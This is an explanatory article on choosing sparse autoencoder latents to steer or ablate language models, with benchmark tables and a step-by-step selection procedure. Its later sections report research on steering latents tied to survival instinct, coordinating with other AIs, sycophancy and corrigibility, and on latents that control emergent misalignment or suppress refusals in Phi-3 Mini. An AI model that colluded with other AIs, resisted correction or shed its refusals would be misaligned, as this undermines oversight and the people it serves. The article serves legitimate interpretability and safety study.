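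The gradient becomes less reliable as the edits get larger, so strong steering has to be tested directly. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest attribution also had the largest response to steering. It did in all 28 when the steps were small, in 16 when the step matched the latent's maximum activation, and in 5 at five times that maximum. Choosing a latent at random would succeed in about 3.

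### How the mean difference did in direct tests

Guo and colleagues also tried using the mean difference to choose latents. They split the prompts into thirds by the log-probability of the correct answer and ranked latents by the difference between their average activations in the top and bottom thirds. If anything, this test should favour the mean difference, because the prompts are labelled by the model's output and not, as with toxicity, by its input.

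Each rule selected up to ten latents per task, and these were ablated together on prompts not used for selection. The table gives the average size of the effect, in standard deviations of the log-probability. The values are calculated from the reported gaps, except for gradient attribution.

| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.467 | 0.511 | 2.165 | 0.310 |
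| Mean difference | 0.136 | 0.516 | 0.370 | 0.074 |
| Correlation | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Rank test | 0.052 | 0.235 | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

Gradient attribution beat correlation, the rank test and the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. It beat the mean difference in 24, and the two were nearly tied on Gemma 2 2B. Its average lead over the mean difference was statistically significant before correcting for five comparisons but not after.

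On three of the four models, the mean difference also did better than the other simple rules. A likely reason is that it favours latents with large values, and setting a large value to zero changes the activations more. This preference put the uninformative latent B first in the worked example, but it may be an advantage here. The result also fits Antverg and Belinkov's finding that rankings based on class averages were more likely than probe-based rankings to select neurons the model uses.

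*MoRFI* is the other direct test, and it uses steering. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on factual questions, varying the share of facts the model didn't already know from 0% to 100%. Llama answered 33% of the development questions correctly after training on known facts, but only 18% after training on unknown ones. The researchers then looked for latents that restored some of the lost accuracy when steered. The mean difference here compares a latent's activation in two fine-tuned models, not on two sets of texts.

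The mean-difference ranking shared only 18–41% of its selections with *MoRFI*, and few of the latents that *MoRFI* rejected helped when steered. The team tested these rejected latents in twelve groups of forty, one for each combination of model, trend and steering direction. In eleven of the groups, steering lowered accuracy on average.

This test puts the mean difference at a disadvantage because it leaves out the latents that both methods selected. Seven of the twelve latents that *MoRFI* presents as its best were also on the mean-difference list. Those twelve had already been chosen from hundreds of candidates for their steering performance, so comparing them with forty unscreened latents exaggerates the gap between the two rankings. The test still shows that a high mean difference is a poor reason to expect any particular latent to help.

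The sign of the difference was also a poor guide to which direction to steer. Decreasing Llama's most useful latent gave the largest improvement, raising accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. That latent had already become less active as the share of unknown facts grew, which would suggest increasing it instead.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* separates latents that respond to particular input tokens from latents that promote particular output tokens. The researchers used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each latent should promote most. This technique multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into token predictions.

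The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. To get the *output score*, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly increased the latent. They then took the token on the list that the model ranked highest and computed

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent increased minus P without. For a highly ranked token, the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly how much more probable the token became.

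One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A mean-difference ranking for texts about primary schools could easily select the first latent, which would work well for detection but poorly for steering.

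Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. A layer that works well for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor source of latents for steering.

Removing latents with low output scores made steering more successful on average, while removing the same number at random did not. The measure of success was how often the generated text contained any of the 20 listed tokens, which favours the output score because that uses the same list. AxBench's steering test is more independent. There, a language model rates whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. These are the scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, out of 2:

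| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means direction, published result | 0.322 | 0.158 |

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that selection improves steering by a factor of two to three, which is roughly the improvement over the published results. Compared with the team's own unfiltered run, the factor is 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so much of the reported improvement comes from differences between that run and the published one. The filter also drops concepts whose latents are hard to steer, which raises the average without improving the remaining latents.

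In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) increased one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Selecting the latents that changed it most, in either direction, gave steering scores 53% higher on average than selecting by output score. This rule doesn't involve any concept, so on its own it can't find latents for a particular one, such as toxicity.

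They also compared 90 SAEs to see whether those with more interpretable latents were better for steering. The rank correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when they kept only the latents their rule selected. A clear description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that steering with it will work.

### Effects on other concepts

Changing a latent may affect other concepts besides the intended one. Mueller and colleagues measured this on their generated sentences. For each value of a concept, such as the past tense or positive sentiment, they set the latent most correlated with it to five times its maximum. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the target and every other concept had changed. With two classes, ranking latents by correlation gives the same order as ranking them by Cohen's *d*, so this selection method was close to a standardised mean difference.

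They defined a latent's selectivity as the change in its target divided by the total change in all the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of SAE. Because the total covers seven to nine concepts, even a selectivity of 0.5 means that the target changed about four times as much as the average of the others. Still, side effects were widespread, even though most latents had predicted only one concept.

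The effect of steering two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between latents were not the cause. Each latent apparently has its own side effects, so a researcher who steers several should expect these to accumulate.

Selecting latents by gradient attribution instead of correlation generally produced much larger changes, but with slightly lower selectivity. A gradient ranking finds latents with a strong effect on the chosen output but doesn't penalise effects on anything else.

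### Cases where the ranking worked

The mean difference has also led researchers to latents that do change behaviour. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used it to clean up steering directions. They kept the N latents with the largest mean difference, set the others to zero, and reconstructed the activations. They then added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the first place, and computed the difference-in-means direction as usual. The result is

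w = Σ_{kept} (m⁺_i − m⁻_i) d_i + e,

where d_i is the decoder direction of latent *i*, and e is the average difference in reconstruction error between the two classes. This equals the original direction minus the contributions of the dropped latents. Latents with small differences contribute little either way, so a few mistakes near the cutoff hardly matter.

For each concept, they counted how many more of 50 answers showed the desired behaviour with steering than without. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAE has 131,072 latents, in percentage points:

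| Concept | Original direction | Top 1,000 latents | Best of four values of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 14 | 18 | 18 |

The scores in the last column are optimistic because they use the best N, chosen after seeing the results. With N fixed at 1,000, the average still rose from 19.7 to 23.3, a gain of only about two answers in 50. Cleaning the directions of linear probes in the same way lowered the average from 17.3 to 13.7. Steering generally got worse as the team added the dropped latents back at increasing strength, which supports treating them as noise. A comparison with 1,000 random latents would show how much of the benefit comes from the ranking. The method uses at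 least 1,000 latents at a time on this model, so its success provides little evidence about any single latent.

A much shorter list, of two latents, worked in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* starts from a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, taken from a copy of the model that someone had edited to stop refusing. Gradient pursuit and FISTA, two algorithms for writing a vector as a combination of a few latents, both picked these two latents. The difference between the average SAE encodings of harmful and harmless texts also gave the same two. The SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so this agreement is very unlikely to be chance.

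The two latents were also enough to change the model's behaviour. Removing their combined direction from the activations suppressed refusals better than removing the original direction, without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test. The researchers warn that the result may not be robust, since they tested only 100 requests on one model and used a single automatic judge of safety. For sycophancy, however, no small combination of latents reproduced the effect of steering in Gemma models.

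Stronger evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, which occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as incorrect medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers ranked the latents of GPT-4o by how much their average activation rose after such fine-tuning, then tested the candidates by steering with them. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Increasing these latents made the original model misbehave, and decreasing them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

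Using the same prompts for both models removes many confounders, as matched pairs of texts do, but it doesn't guarantee that the mean difference will work well. *MoRFI* also compared two models on the same questions, and the mean difference gave much worse results.

The ranking also returned many latents unrelated to misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7–27% of latents changed after fine-tuning. In middle layers, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while latents for refusal and empathy became less active. The changes mostly involved prompt structure in early layers and output structure in later ones. The researchers therefore sorted the latents by meaning and selected about 30 per model before steering.

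### Shortlisting first, then testing

These results suggest using the mean difference to find candidates and a separate test to choose among them. For latents that make a model write toxic messages, the procedure could be:

1. *Shortlist.* Rank all latents by mean difference and keep a few hundred. Include latents that are less active on toxic texts, and check the list for confounders.
2. *Choose an output to measure.* This could be the log-probability of a toxic reply minus that of a harmless one. The gradient estimate depends on this choice.
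3. *Rank by gradient attribution.* Average the estimate over prompts that played no part in the shortlist. For ablation, multiply each latent's value by its gradient on every prompt before averaging, since averaging them separately can be badly wrong.
4. *Intervene.* Ablate or steer the best 20 to 40 latents one at a time, trying both directions and several strengths.
5. *Compare with random latents.* Give them the same range of strengths, and match them to the candidates by layer and by how often they are active.
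6. *Confirm.* Test the winners once on new prompts at the strengths already chosen. Measure fluency and other concepts as well as toxicity.

The shortlist restricts the search to latents associated with the concept, because many latents can change the probability of a toxic reply for unrelated reasons, such as by making the model switch language or stop writing. It doesn't reduce gradient computation, since one backward pass covers the whole dictionary.

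*MoRFI* is a useful example to follow for the fourth and sixth steps. It first steered every candidate at one fixed strength, kept up to forty that improved accuracy, and tuned the strength for each. It then tested the twelve leading latents on 10,481 new questions, and all of them still improved the fully trained models' accuracy. Control latents, which had hardly changed during fine-tuning, mostly lowered accuracy.

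The same multiple of two latents can disturb the model by very different amounts, which makes it difficult to match their strengths fairly. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) adjusts each feature's strength to reach seven target values of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the originals. Random latents tuned this way provide a stricter control, because a candidate can't score higher than they do just by disrupting the model more.

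The gradient prediction and the measured effect are most informative together. Suppose that ablating matched random latents changes the toxicity measure by no more than 0.03, and that four latents give these invented results:

| Latent | Mean difference | Gradient prediction | Measured effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Q | 2.5 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| R | 2.0 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
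| S | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

P has the largest mean difference and may be an excellent detector, but ablating it does nothing. Q is correlated with toxicity and also contributes to it. R looked promising until the researcher ablated it, perhaps because the gradient changes along the edit. S has a strong effect but would not have made the shortlist. It may be unrelated to toxicity, or it may help the model write toxic replies without responding to toxic input. Five of *MoRFI*'s twelve best latents were missing from the mean-difference list, so before discarding S, it is worth reading the texts that activate it and checking what else changes when it is ablated.
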